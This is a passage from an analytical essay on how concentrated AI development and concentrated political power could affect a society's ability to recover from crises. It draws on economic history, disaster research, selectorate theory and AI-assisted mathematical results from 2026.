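A society that relies on AI may also lose people who could do the work without it. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how this could happen. AI produces work that looks like that of skilled employees, so managers conclude that they need fewer skilled employees and hire fewer beginners. Fewer people then learn by working alongside experts. The loss is hard to see while everything runs normally, but it matters when a system fails in an unfamiliar way. Rohde warns that companies may keep up their output "while losing recovery capacity".

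The AWS outage illustrates why those skills matter. The software could not restore the addresses it had deleted, so an engineer had to do it by hand. Engineers then had to revive a stalled system without an established procedure, and they tried several fixes before one worked. If they had depended on an AI tool running in the same region, they might have lost it just when they needed it.

The evidence that AI is causing such a loss is still thin. Rohde combines existing research and does not measure anyone's skills. Much of that research shows that people have to check AI-written code, which is a reason to keep skilled staff but not evidence that their skills are declining. Rohde also cites a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers, working on large projects they knew well, took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The trial shows that people can misjudge how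 much AI helps them, but it did not test how well they worked without AI after getting used to it. AI tools have also improved a lot since then.

Better tools could make the problem worse, because people have much less reason to stay in practice when an AI fails once every few years than when it often makes mistakes. AI can also help people learn, so the loss of skill is not inevitable, and Rohde accepts that companies with strong engineering practices may benefit from AI. Hiring may be the best thing to watch. If an industry in which careers last forty years stops taking on beginners for ten, it ends up about a quarter smaller, with nobody in the first ten years of a career. Training people with ten years' experience would then take another ten years, even if the industry could buy new software in a week.

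## Whether many innovators find more than a few

Skilled staff can restore a system they know, but if it is beyond repair, someone has to invent a new one. The case against concentration assumes that many independent innovators do this better than a few large ones. Economic historians have debated that assumption for decades, and mathematics in 2026 provides a new test of it.

### Exploring and catching up

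In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, an essay for the International Monetary Fund that draws on the book *How Progress Ends*, Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues that central direction helps at some times and hurts at others. Centralised systems can catch up fast because they are good at exploiting existing technology, but decentralised systems are better at looking for things nobody has found yet. Soviet planners could manage standardised production, but they had no benchmarks for judging a factory's performance when the technology was uncertain.

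Frey's main example is computing. Nikita Khrushchev tried to create a Soviet Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow. The Soviet Union had plenty of scientific talent, but government officials directed the work at Zelenograd. In Silicon Valley, start-ups tried different things at the same time, and an engineer whose boss rejected an idea could take it to another company.

Frey tells a similar story about Japan. Close coordination between carmakers and their suppliers helped make Japanese autoworkers 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes. The same close ties slowed Japan when software became more important than hardware. American start-ups did better, partly because US competition policy had forced IBM to sell software separately and broken up the telephone company AT&T.

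These countries differed in many other ways. Western governments restricted computer exports to the Soviet Union, for example, and Soviet customers could rarely choose a better product. Silicon Valley also benefited a lot from central spending. In the early 1960s several American companies competed to make integrated circuits, but the US government bought nearly all of them, mostly for missiles and the Moon programme.

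Frey's evidence about AI was already out of date. The essay cites language models' scores of about 5% on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, as a sign that scale alone would not bring breakthroughs. OpenAI's o3 had scored over 75% on that test nine months before the essay appeared.

The distinction between exploring and catching up is still useful for thinking about recovery, because restoring an old system is more like catching up, while adapting to changed conditions requires exploration.

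### Europe's many rulers

*The European Miracle* (Eric Jones, 1981), *A Culture of Growth* (Joel Mokyr, 2016) and *Escape from Rome* (Walter Scheidel, 2019) make a similar argument about the whole of Europe. Rome was the only state ever to rule most of Europe's people. After it fell, Europe stayed divided, while one dynasty after another reunited China. Jones emphasises competition between states, which made it dangerous to ignore a useful technology that neighbours had. Mokyr emphasises that thinkers who angered one ruler could move or publish elsewhere. After the Inquisition banned Galileo's work, a publisher in the Dutch city of Leiden brought out his last book in 1638. Scheidel argues that modern growth depended on the failure of every later attempt to rebuild a European empire.

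The standard example is Columbus. The king of Portugal's experts rejected his plan to reach Asia by sailing west, but he could take it to Spain, whose rulers eventually paid for the voyage. When the Ming court ended its own Indian Ocean voyages in the 1430s, no rival Chinese ruler could resume them. The Columbus case is weaker evidence for decentralisation than it seems, because the Portuguese experts were right. Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, and survived only because America was in the way. Because he could ask a second ruler, he got funding for a bad plan, and his voyage led to a catastrophe for the people already living in the Americas.

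Political division alone was clearly not enough. India was also divided for long periods, and Europe had been divided for over a thousand years before the industrial revolution. Song China, which ruled most Chinese people in the eleventh century, was probably the most inventive society of its time. Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) credits Britain's lead over the richest parts of China largely to accessible coal and resources from the Americas. Historians have only one industrial revolution to study, so they cannot separate these explanations with much confidence. Rivalry between states also did great harm. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands.

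Mokyr answers that Europe was divided politically but much less intellectually. Scholars in different countries read one another's books and letters, so an idea that one ruler suppressed could still reach everybody else. If Mokyr is right, having several AI developers helps most when they publish their methods, which the leading ones now do much less than in 2019.

### Programmes too large for scattered groups

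The best cases on the other side are projects that small groups could not have carried out. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, many of them building and running plants to make bomb material. Germany also had excellent physicists, but its research groups competed for small supplies of uranium and heavy water, and none built a working reactor. The Apollo programme needed some 400,000 people at its peak and landed astronauts on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal.

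Both programmes had a clear goal and started from fairly well understood science. For the bomb, much of that science came from very small groups. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out in Sweden what had happened. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls then calculated in Birmingham that a bomb would need surprisingly little uranium. Meitner, Frisch and Peierls were all refugees from the Nazis, as were many scientists on the Manhattan Project, so the project benefited from the kind of escape route that Mokyr describes.

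We also tend to remember the large programmes that worked. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers for AI. Its planners chose specialised machines, which ordinary computers soon overtook, and the project never had the commercial effect its backers hoped for.

The eradication of smallpox may be the most useful example for recovery, because it combined the two approaches. The World Health Organization coordinated the intensified campaign, which began in 1967, and central suppliers provided reliable vaccine. The original plan was to vaccinate nearly everyone. But in eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a doctor named William Foege did not have enough vaccine for that, so his team tracked down each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. This worked so well that the campaign adopted it elsewhere. A central body could supply the vaccine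 and spread the method, but the method came from a team dealing with a local shortage.

### Research that needs expensive AI

Researchers cannot split the cost of training a frontier model, like that of enriching uranium, into many small independent projects. Universities have therefore fallen far behind. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which uses a broader category of notable models, put companies' share at nearly 90% in 2024.

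*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed a small sample of 50 researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources, and 66% rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower. The paper also tested what academic hardware could train. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 chips. With optimised software, four newer chips could train it in 18 days, which reduced the total from 192 chip-days to 72. But the open-weight Kimi K3 has 2,800 times as many parameters as Pythia-1B.

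The gap matters less to scientists who only want to use AI. The worry is that they may all end up working on the same things. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000. A second model placed papers on similar subjects close together in a mathematical space, which let the researchers measure how wide a range of subjects a sample of papers covered.

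Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that scientists were focusing on the same popular results without building on each other's work. Individual scientists still had good reasons to use AI. Those who did published three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations, although this may be because more ambitious or better funded scientists adopted AI first.

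Hao and colleagues say that AI use shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but their comparison does not support so broad a claim. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so the 4.63% narrowing they report does not apply to science as a whole. Most of the data also predates chatbots, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more encouraging. It links the use of AI to more novel papers and more citations, especially when researchers adapt AI to their field instead of just applying it. The two findings are compatible, because many papers can cover the same subjects even if each combines ideas in an unusual way.

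Neither result shows that having few AI suppliers narrows research. Hao and colleagues found that the narrowing had most to do with data, because scientists use AI where data is plentiful. Having more suppliers would probably not change that. The narrowing could be a serious problem after an unfamiliar shock, because people would have very little data about the shock.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for the effects of concentration, because mathematicians need almost no equipment and a computer can check a proof. OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28, 2026. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced on September 21 that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems.

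On October 6 the company published 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Complete computer-checked proofs were provided for 42%. Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that most experts had expected the opposite of one result, which shows that a quantum computer with access to the right classical data could carry out any quantum operation efficiently. This counts against Frey's prediction that language models would default to the consensus in their training data, as a model trained in 1633 would have insisted that the Sun goes round the Earth.

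In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis after working with Claude for about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. This means that computing a quantity called the permanent of an n × n table of numbers takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of n. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and OpenAI's as exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), so Anthropic's is somewhat stronger.

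No university trained a model that did anything like this, so concentrated production of AI probably produced these results sooner. There was more than one producer, though. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also mentions advances from Google, and competition may have pushed all three companies to go faster. Competition also led to duplicated work, with two of the best-equipped organizations in the world finishing the same problem on the same day while nobody was working on thousands of less famous problems.

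Most of the October results needed little computing. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. If each failure took as much computing as each success, the full cost was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Many mathematics departments could have afforded that, but they did not have access to the model.

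### Results from outside the companies

Outsiders soon made major advances too. On November 23, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Otakar Borůvka devised the first algorithm for finding one in 1926, to help plan an electricity grid. The new algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. The researchers say that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI sells to the public, and that their own work was to check, simplify and explain them.

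That was 48 days after OpenAI's October release. Earlier in the autumn, Adam Bouland and four colleagues had helped answer a question from Fortnow's 1989 doctoral thesis. Fortnow says it is one of several of his open questions that researchers have been solving with the help of AI. Outsiders can therefore reach the research frontier on at least some problems with models they can buy, and they have not had to wait long for those models.

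Some of this work is closer to what a damaged society would need. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Dmitry Rybin (2026) gave single agents open problems from public collections, including ten that commercial software and human-designed methods had failed to solve for nine years. The problems belong to a class that includes scheduling, packing and network design. Rybin found that one agent outperformed all existing software, running for 30 minutes on average. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported similar results using 300 agents. Rybin chose the problems, so they may not be typical. Still, a planner could use such agents to route repair crews or decide which power lines to rebuild first.

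Most of the other results have no obvious use in a crisis. Aaronson knew of no direct practical application for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas. Understanding them will take time. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on the unique games conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved, but she found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of computer code, and people had not had time to understand it when it appeared. A few companies can produce answers faster than anyone else, but many people may still be needed to work out what the answers are good for, unless AI does that too.

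Outsiders also learned little about how OpenAI got its results. The company published prompts for only ten of them. Gary Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that without knowing the method, nobody could tell whether it would work outside mathematics. This matters for recovery because few answers in a crisis are as easy to check as a proof.

### Faster for whom

Established mathematicians may be among those who benefit most from AI. Matt Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career" and has used it to prove new theorems and write software. Younger mathematicians are much less happy. Three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions and published the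 results on October 29. The figures below come from Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* and from Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% say it has fallen | 9% say it has risen |
| Getting a permanent academic job | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |
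| Motivation to do research | 77% feel less | 10% feel more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The respondents were volunteers, most of them in the United States, and people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to reply. The question about whether their chance of staying in mathematics had changed "over the last couple of months" did not mention AI, so worries about funding could have affected the answers. People also do not always do what they expect to. While 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8% had already decided to. On the other hand, almost all of them answered before the October release, and all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a new survey might well find more pessimism.

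According to DeepTech, about 17% of the respondents were paying $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription, often out of modest stipends and for fear of falling behind. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a scheme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of the company's best ChatGPT models. This should help with the subscription fees, but the scheme does not include models that OpenAI has not released.

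The survey also found that some researchers have stopped talking about unfinished work, because a colleague with a good model might solve the problem first. One respondent described a visitor who heard about a problem the respondent's group was still working on and came back with an AI-generated proof. This is a drawback of wide access as much as of concentration, since the visitor presumably used a model that anyone could buy. When researchers keep unfinished work to themselves, it is harder for people in different places to build on one another's ideas, which Mokyr thought was essential to Europe's success.

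Universities could reduce the incentive for secrecy. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that mathematicians care less about who proved a theorem first, and that departments hire people for their talks, discussion and mentoring as well as their papers. They also outline research labs where people think through problems together and check what the AI produces. Such labs would train people to judge an AI's answers.

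## How concentrated power affects recovery from crises

A society may have many people with good ideas and still recover badly from a crisis if its rulers have little reason to act on those ideas. Economists, archaeologists and political scientists have asked whether societies ruled by few people cope worse with disasters, and whether disasters concentrate power further. If both are true, each crisis makes the next one harder to recover from. Nearly all of this research is about political power, so it applies to frontier AI only where control over AI changes who controls the government.

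### Kemp on inequality and collapse

Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, makes the broadest case against rule by a few in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). Kemp calls a society a "Goliath" if one group dominates the rest through violence. According to Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp thinks Goliaths grow from some mix of three "fuels": resources that are easy to see, steal and store, such as grain; weapons that a few people can monopolise, such as bronze swords; and land that people cannot easily leave.

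In Kemp's account, an elite accumulates wealth and turns it into political power. Its members compete for status and take more from everyone else, which weakens the society. Eventually a drought, a rebellion or an invasion brings the society down, because the people in charge care more about keeping power than about solving the problem. One of Kemp's examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement in what is now Turkey, where houses were of similar size for about 1,000 years. Inequality then doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later the settlement was empty.

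Kemp also argues that collapse has often been good for ordinary people. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, its inhabitants were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and people around the Mediterranean started getting taller again only after Rome declined. Someone who judges recovery by palaces and tax receipts might therefore think a society was ruined when its farmers were eating better. Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to benefit people in the same way, because they now depend on much more complicated systems.

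It is hard to tell from histories of collapse alone whether inequality causes collapse, because many successful states also became more unequal as they grew. Suppose inequality had risen in 90 of 100 societies that collapsed. That would be strong evidence of a link if inequality had risen in only 30 of 100 similar societies that survived the same kinds of shock, but it would be no evidence if inequality had risen in 90 of those too.

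Kemp counts data as a modern lootable resource and autonomous drones as monopolisable weapons, and fears a "Silicon Goliath" that uses advanced algorithms to crush democracy. Scarce AI chips fit these categories well, but model parameters fit less well because anyone can run a published model without taking it from its owner.

### Participation in ancient societies

The anthropologist Peter Peregrine made a more systematic comparison, of 21 pre-Columbian societies that went through 15 natural disasters between them. He compared conditions in the century before each disaster with those in the century after. Societies that encouraged more people to take part in political decisions held up better in population, regional organization and communal ritual.

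Peregrine infers political participation in ancient societies from archaeological evidence. Statues that glorify a named ruler and graves full of exotic goods suggest that a few people kept power to themselves. Signs of communal feasting suggest that leaders shared it more widely.

Some psychologists have argued that strict social norms, rather than participation, help societies survive. In *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies*, Peregrine tested both ideas on 33 societies and 22 disasters, and the results favoured participation. According to *Participation, inclusion, democracy, and resilience*, a review of this research, his explanation is that participation makes a society more flexible and creates ties that make people more likely to help one another.

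The relationship between participation and resilience is modest. In Peregrine's study of 20 societies that lived through the sudden volcanic cooling after 536 CE, the correlation was 0.465, so differences in participation account for about a fifth of the differences in resilience (r² = 0.22). Fertile land and plentiful stored food might make rulers more willing to share power and also help people survive a drought, in which case the correlation would overstate the effect of participation.

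Another problem is that Peregrine's measures give higher resilience scores to societies that changed little after a disaster. A society that kept an oppressive government through a famine could therefore score higher than if it had replaced that government with a better one. The results are better evidence about absorbing a shock than about adapting to changed conditions, where access to frontier AI would probably matter most.

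### How long states last

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) asked whether states grow more fragile with age. They used survival analysis to estimate, for each age, the risk that a state that had lasted that long would soon end. The website Resilience reports that the study used two databases, one with 324 states and the other with 291 polities.

A state's risk of ending rose for about its first 200 years and then levelled off. An earlier study of 42 empires found the same risk at every age. The risk would rise slowly if inequality gradually weakened states, and Scheffer and colleagues suggest inequality as a possible mechanism. But age is not a measure of inequality, and many other things could build up over two centuries, such as debt, worn-out soil or powerful neighbours.

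Kemp co-wrote the study and compiled one of its databases, so it is not independent support for his position either. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes its data as provisional. It records an end both when all of a state's institutions collapse and when a warlord founds a new dynasty but leaves the tax administration in place. The end of a regime might even allow people living under a terrible government to begin recovering.

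### Deaths in modern disasters

Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) covers annual disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

Floods and storms are hard to compare across countries, so later researchers often studied earthquakes, whose strength scientists can measure. *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores and Smith, 2012) reports that these studies also found fewer deaths in democracies.

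Democracy still may not be the cause. Democracies also tend to be richer, with more capable officials and a freer press. In early 2010, earthquakes struck Haiti and Chile, which both had elected presidents. Chile's earthquake released about 500 times as much energy but killed around 500 people, while Haiti's killed at least tens of thousands. Chile, unlike Haiti, had enforced strict building codes for decades. The number of people with political power explains little of the difference in deaths.

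Death tolls are also an incomplete measure of recovery, because a government can save nearly everyone from a flood and still leave them in temporary housing for ten years.

### Why rulers with few supporters may neglect relief

Selectorate theory gives one reason democracies might protect people better. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a part in choosing the leader, such as all adult citizens in a democracy or the senior officers in a military junta. The winning coalition is the smaller group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

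To stay in power, a leader has to offer each member of their coalition more than a rival would. Private rewards, such as cash or contracts, are split among only the people the leader wants to keep, so each gets less as the coalition grows. A public good such as flood protection benefits everyone, and adding another person doesn't reduce what the others get. Leaders therefore do better by paying their supporters when the coalition is small and by providing public goods when it is large.

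Suppose a country of two million people could spend $100 million on flood defences worth $1,000 to each of them. The defences would be worth 20 times what they cost, but the leader may still prefer to hand out the money:

| Supporters the leader must keep | Cash for each supporter | Value of the defences to each | What keeps their support better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | $200 | $1,000 | Flood defences |
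| 150,000 | $667 | $1,000 | Flood defences |
| 15,000 | $6,667 | $1,000 | Cash |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 | Cash |

The leader's choice changes at 100,000 essential supporters. If AI replaced enough soldiers, police and officials to cut the coalition from 150,000 to 15,000, the leader would stop building flood defences, even though they would cost the same and save as many people. In a country with only 1,000 essential supporters, the leader already wouldn't build them, so cutting the number to 100 would change nothing for flood victims.

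A smaller coalition also makes the remaining supporters more loyal. If the selectorate has 1.5 million members and a rival picks supporters at random, someone who deserts a leader has a 10% chance of a place in the rival's coalition when both coalitions have 150,000 members, but only a 1% chance when both have 15,000. Supporters with so little chance of regaining their place will put up with a leader who handles disasters very badly.

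AI could also make public goods cheaper. If it cut the cost of the flood defences to $10 million, a leader who divided that money among 15,000 supporters instead could give each only $667. The defences are worth more than that to each supporter, so the leader would once again choose to build them. But this would not help if the coalition had shrunk to a few hundred people.

The theory is about how many supporters a leader needs, not how many companies make AI. A government that needs votes from half the adult population still has good reason to help flood victims, even if one company supplies all its AI. That reason weakens when AI lets the government rule without those voters, as in the coups Davidson and colleagues describe.

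### What leaders lose when people die

Quiroz Flores and Smith tested the theory with an international disaster database and records of protests and leaders' time in office. In countries with large coalitions, disasters had little effect on protests or leaders' time in office unless they killed many people, in which case protests increased and leaders lost office sooner. In countries with small coalitions, disasters led to more protests and to leaders losing office sooner, but the number of deaths made little difference.

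This fits the theory well, because deaths mainly harm leaders with large coalitions politically. Autocrats still have reasons to fear disasters, since survivors often end up together in camps, where they can organise more easily, and the disaster may also weaken the police and the army. An autocrat can deal with that danger by controlling the survivors instead of rescuing them.

In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write that leaders who fear revolution can either provide more public goods or restrict the ones that help people organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. Cheap AI surveillance would make restriction more attractive. It could remove the main political consequence that autocrats still face after disasters.

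Even selfish rulers protect what they need. Quiroz Flores (2018), in *Protecting People from Natural Disasters*, found that countries with capitals near the coast did more to monitor sea levels, whatever their political system. A ruler who depended on a few data centres would probably protect them, and the people living nearby, very well.

Large coalitions do not guarantee fair treatment either. Quiroz Flores and Smith cite research on hurricane relief in Florida in which storm intensity explained only about 49% of the variation in aid. Much of the rest depended on political alignment and voter turnout.

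### Centralised states that coped well

Some of the best disaster responses on record came from governments in which very few people held power. The historian Pierre-Étienne Will has described how officials of China's Qing dynasty dealt with a severe drought in the north in 1743 and 1744. They brought in grain from state granaries elsewhere and fed well over a million people for months. Few European governments of the time could have done the same.

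Cuba is harder for selectorate theory to explain. Oxfam America found that six hurricanes between 1996 and 2002 killed only 16 people there, although Cuba was a fairly poor one-party state. The government could order evacuations, but it also relied on neighbourhood groups that rehearsed every year and knew who would need help. Few people held power in Cuba, but many took part in the response, and Peregrine's measures might not separate those two things.

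After an earthquake in Sichuan killed nearly 70,000 people in 2008, China rebuilt quickly but made it dangerous to investigate why buildings had collapsed. The government told richer provinces to help rebuild particular damaged areas, and builders finished most of the work within about two years. Thousands of the dead were children in badly built schools. Police pressured parents who demanded an investigation, and a court jailed an activist who had collected evidence.

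The worst failures of centralised states have often involved people withholding bad news or criticism from leaders. During China's famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions, local officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, and the government took grain from starving villages based on those reports. Mao Zedong had dismissed his defence minister for criticising the policy. Concentrated power seems to work best in a crisis when the remedy is already known and the main job is to move supplies, and it is most dangerous when the leader's own policy is the problem.

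### What remains after an emergency

A crisis can leave power more concentrated if those who gain power during it don't give it all back. Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments never give all of it back. In a war or depression, the public demands action and the government takes on new powers. It gives up some of them afterwards, but keeps more power than it would have had without the crisis. Higgs called this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

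The effect is easy to miss if one looks only at government spending. During the Second World War, US federal spending rose from about 10% of national income in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell to a little more than 10% by 1948. But employers still deduct income tax from American wages under a system that Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for the war. Higgs thought such lasting changes in law, and in what people accept from government, mattered more than spending.

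Emergency powers follow a similar pattern, with large differences between countries:

- **United States:** Congress passed a law in 1976 to stop emergencies from continuing indefinitely, and presidents now have to renew each one every year. They often do. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.
- **France:** The government declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later, but parliament had by then put several of its police powers into ordinary law.
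- **United Kingdom:** Most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired after two years, as parliament had planned.

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2021) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to become less democratic during a state of emergency. If the risk in an ordinary year were 4%, it would rise to 7%, so most democracies would still avoid decline. The figure also doesn't show how much of the decline the emergencies caused, because countries declare them when they are already in trouble, and a leader who wants to weaken the courts may use one as an excuse.

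The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 also had a small ratchet effect, since officials lifted the order but gained a promise of earlier access to new models. Earlier access may well be good for safety, and it is a much smaller expansion of government power than Higgs had in mind. In a longer crisis, the government could ask for much more.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

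The best evidence that unrest and AI can strengthen each other comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of more than 9,000 protests and other incidents with records of government purchases. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their areas.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest also buy more surveillance. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which the police can't control. Where local governments had already bought more facial recognition, weather that normally encouraged protest led to less protest than it did elsewhere.

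The companies also benefited. In the two years after winning government contracts, they produced almost 50% more software, including products for ordinary customers, and became more likely to export. Unrest therefore led to government spending that helped the suppliers improve their AI, and better AI could help officials suppress the next protest. This also suggests that the link Frey sees between central control and weak innovation is not universal, since a technology can advance quickly under an autocracy that buys a lot of it.

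The study covers one technology in one country, mostly before the pandemic. News reports may also miss protests that censors hid. The study still matters for recovery because protest is one way a government without free elections can discover that its policy has failed. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns after ten people died in a fire in Ürümqi. The government dropped most of its restrictions within two weeks. The economy was also suffering, so the protests may not have been decisive, but they show that surveillance had not yet made this kind of correction impossible.

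### If the AI boom ends in a bust

A financial crisis could concentrate AI without any government taking new powers. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those in the railway industry could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

After the American financial panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's railway track went bankrupt. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan merged many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled roughly two-thirds of the track. The track was still there, but customers had fewer companies to choose from.

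A few companies would already control much of the AI industry when a bust began. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* quotes Wheeler as saying that three companies control two-thirds of US cloud computing capacity. If investors stopped funding AI, a developer with no other business could run out of money within months. A company that also earned billions from advertising or online shopping could wait, then buy the developer's chips and hire its researchers cheaply.

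The largest technology companies could also get into financial trouble. West (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter, 71% more than a year earlier. According to a forecast in the same testimony, the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but bring in only half of that in cash, so they would have to find about $1.5 trillion elsewhere. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse these companies a bailout. A bailout would keep the data centres running, but it could also preserve the concentration that a bust might otherwise break up.

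How long the effect lasted would depend on whether new developers could enter the market. Some economists regard AI as a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. They point out that models are expensive to train but cheap to use, and that popular models attract data that improves them. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If they are right, new companies could replace the lost ones, although investors who had just lost large sums might take years to fund them.

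Past busts also left useful things behind. The telecoms companies that failed around 2001 had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and the surplus made internet access cheaper for years. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could be the equivalent for AI, but finds that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are missing. AI chips also go out of date much faster than cable.

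A war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips and probably crash AI shares. The number of independent AI developers might then fall just as many countries started looking for help.

### Crises that spread power more widely

Crises do not always favour people in power. Observatory's *Climate Crises Can Lead to Improved Social Cooperation and Economy* describes research by Carmine Guerriero and Giacomo Benati on ancient Mesopotamia, where climate shocks led to more cooperation and a wider distribution of power. Rulers needed other people's work to keep the fields productive, especially in a drought, so they had to offer something in return.

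The Black Death killed as much as half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. Kemp counts it among the crises that reduced inequality and sped up the decline of feudalism. Workers had become scarce, so they could demand higher wages. English landowners tried to cap wages by law, but they could not enforce the cap for long. Landlords in much of eastern Europe were more successful, and over the following centuries they tied peasants more tightly to the land.

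The same disaster can have opposite effects in two countries. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 struck Aceh in Indonesia and the coast of Sri Lanka during long civil wars in both places. In Aceh, the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement within eight months, which gave the province much more control over its own affairs. In Sri Lanka, the government and the rebels quarrelled over who should distribute the aid, and full-scale war resumed in 2006. The political situation in each place before the tsunami seems to have mattered more than the tsunami itself.

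We should be careful about applying old evidence to a world with advanced AI. Scheffer told the University of Exeter that modern societies should not expect to be immune to what destabilised earlier ones, and unfairness and scarcity can still cause unrest. But most ancient collapses stayed within one region, as Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* points out, so people elsewhere could carry on. Many farmers could also escape a bad ruler by moving away, which is much harder with border controls and facial recognition.

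The biggest difference from past crises is probably the value of human labour. Mesopotamian farmers and English ploughmen gained power after disasters because nobody else could do their work. They would have had much less to bargain with if machines could have done it.

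## What could preserve the capacity to recover

People who will have little bargaining power after a crisis need to secure what they can beforehand. Many governments are trying to do this with AI, mostly through projects they call sovereign AI. These projects vary a lot in how much they would help in an emergency.

### Sovereign AI and its suppliers

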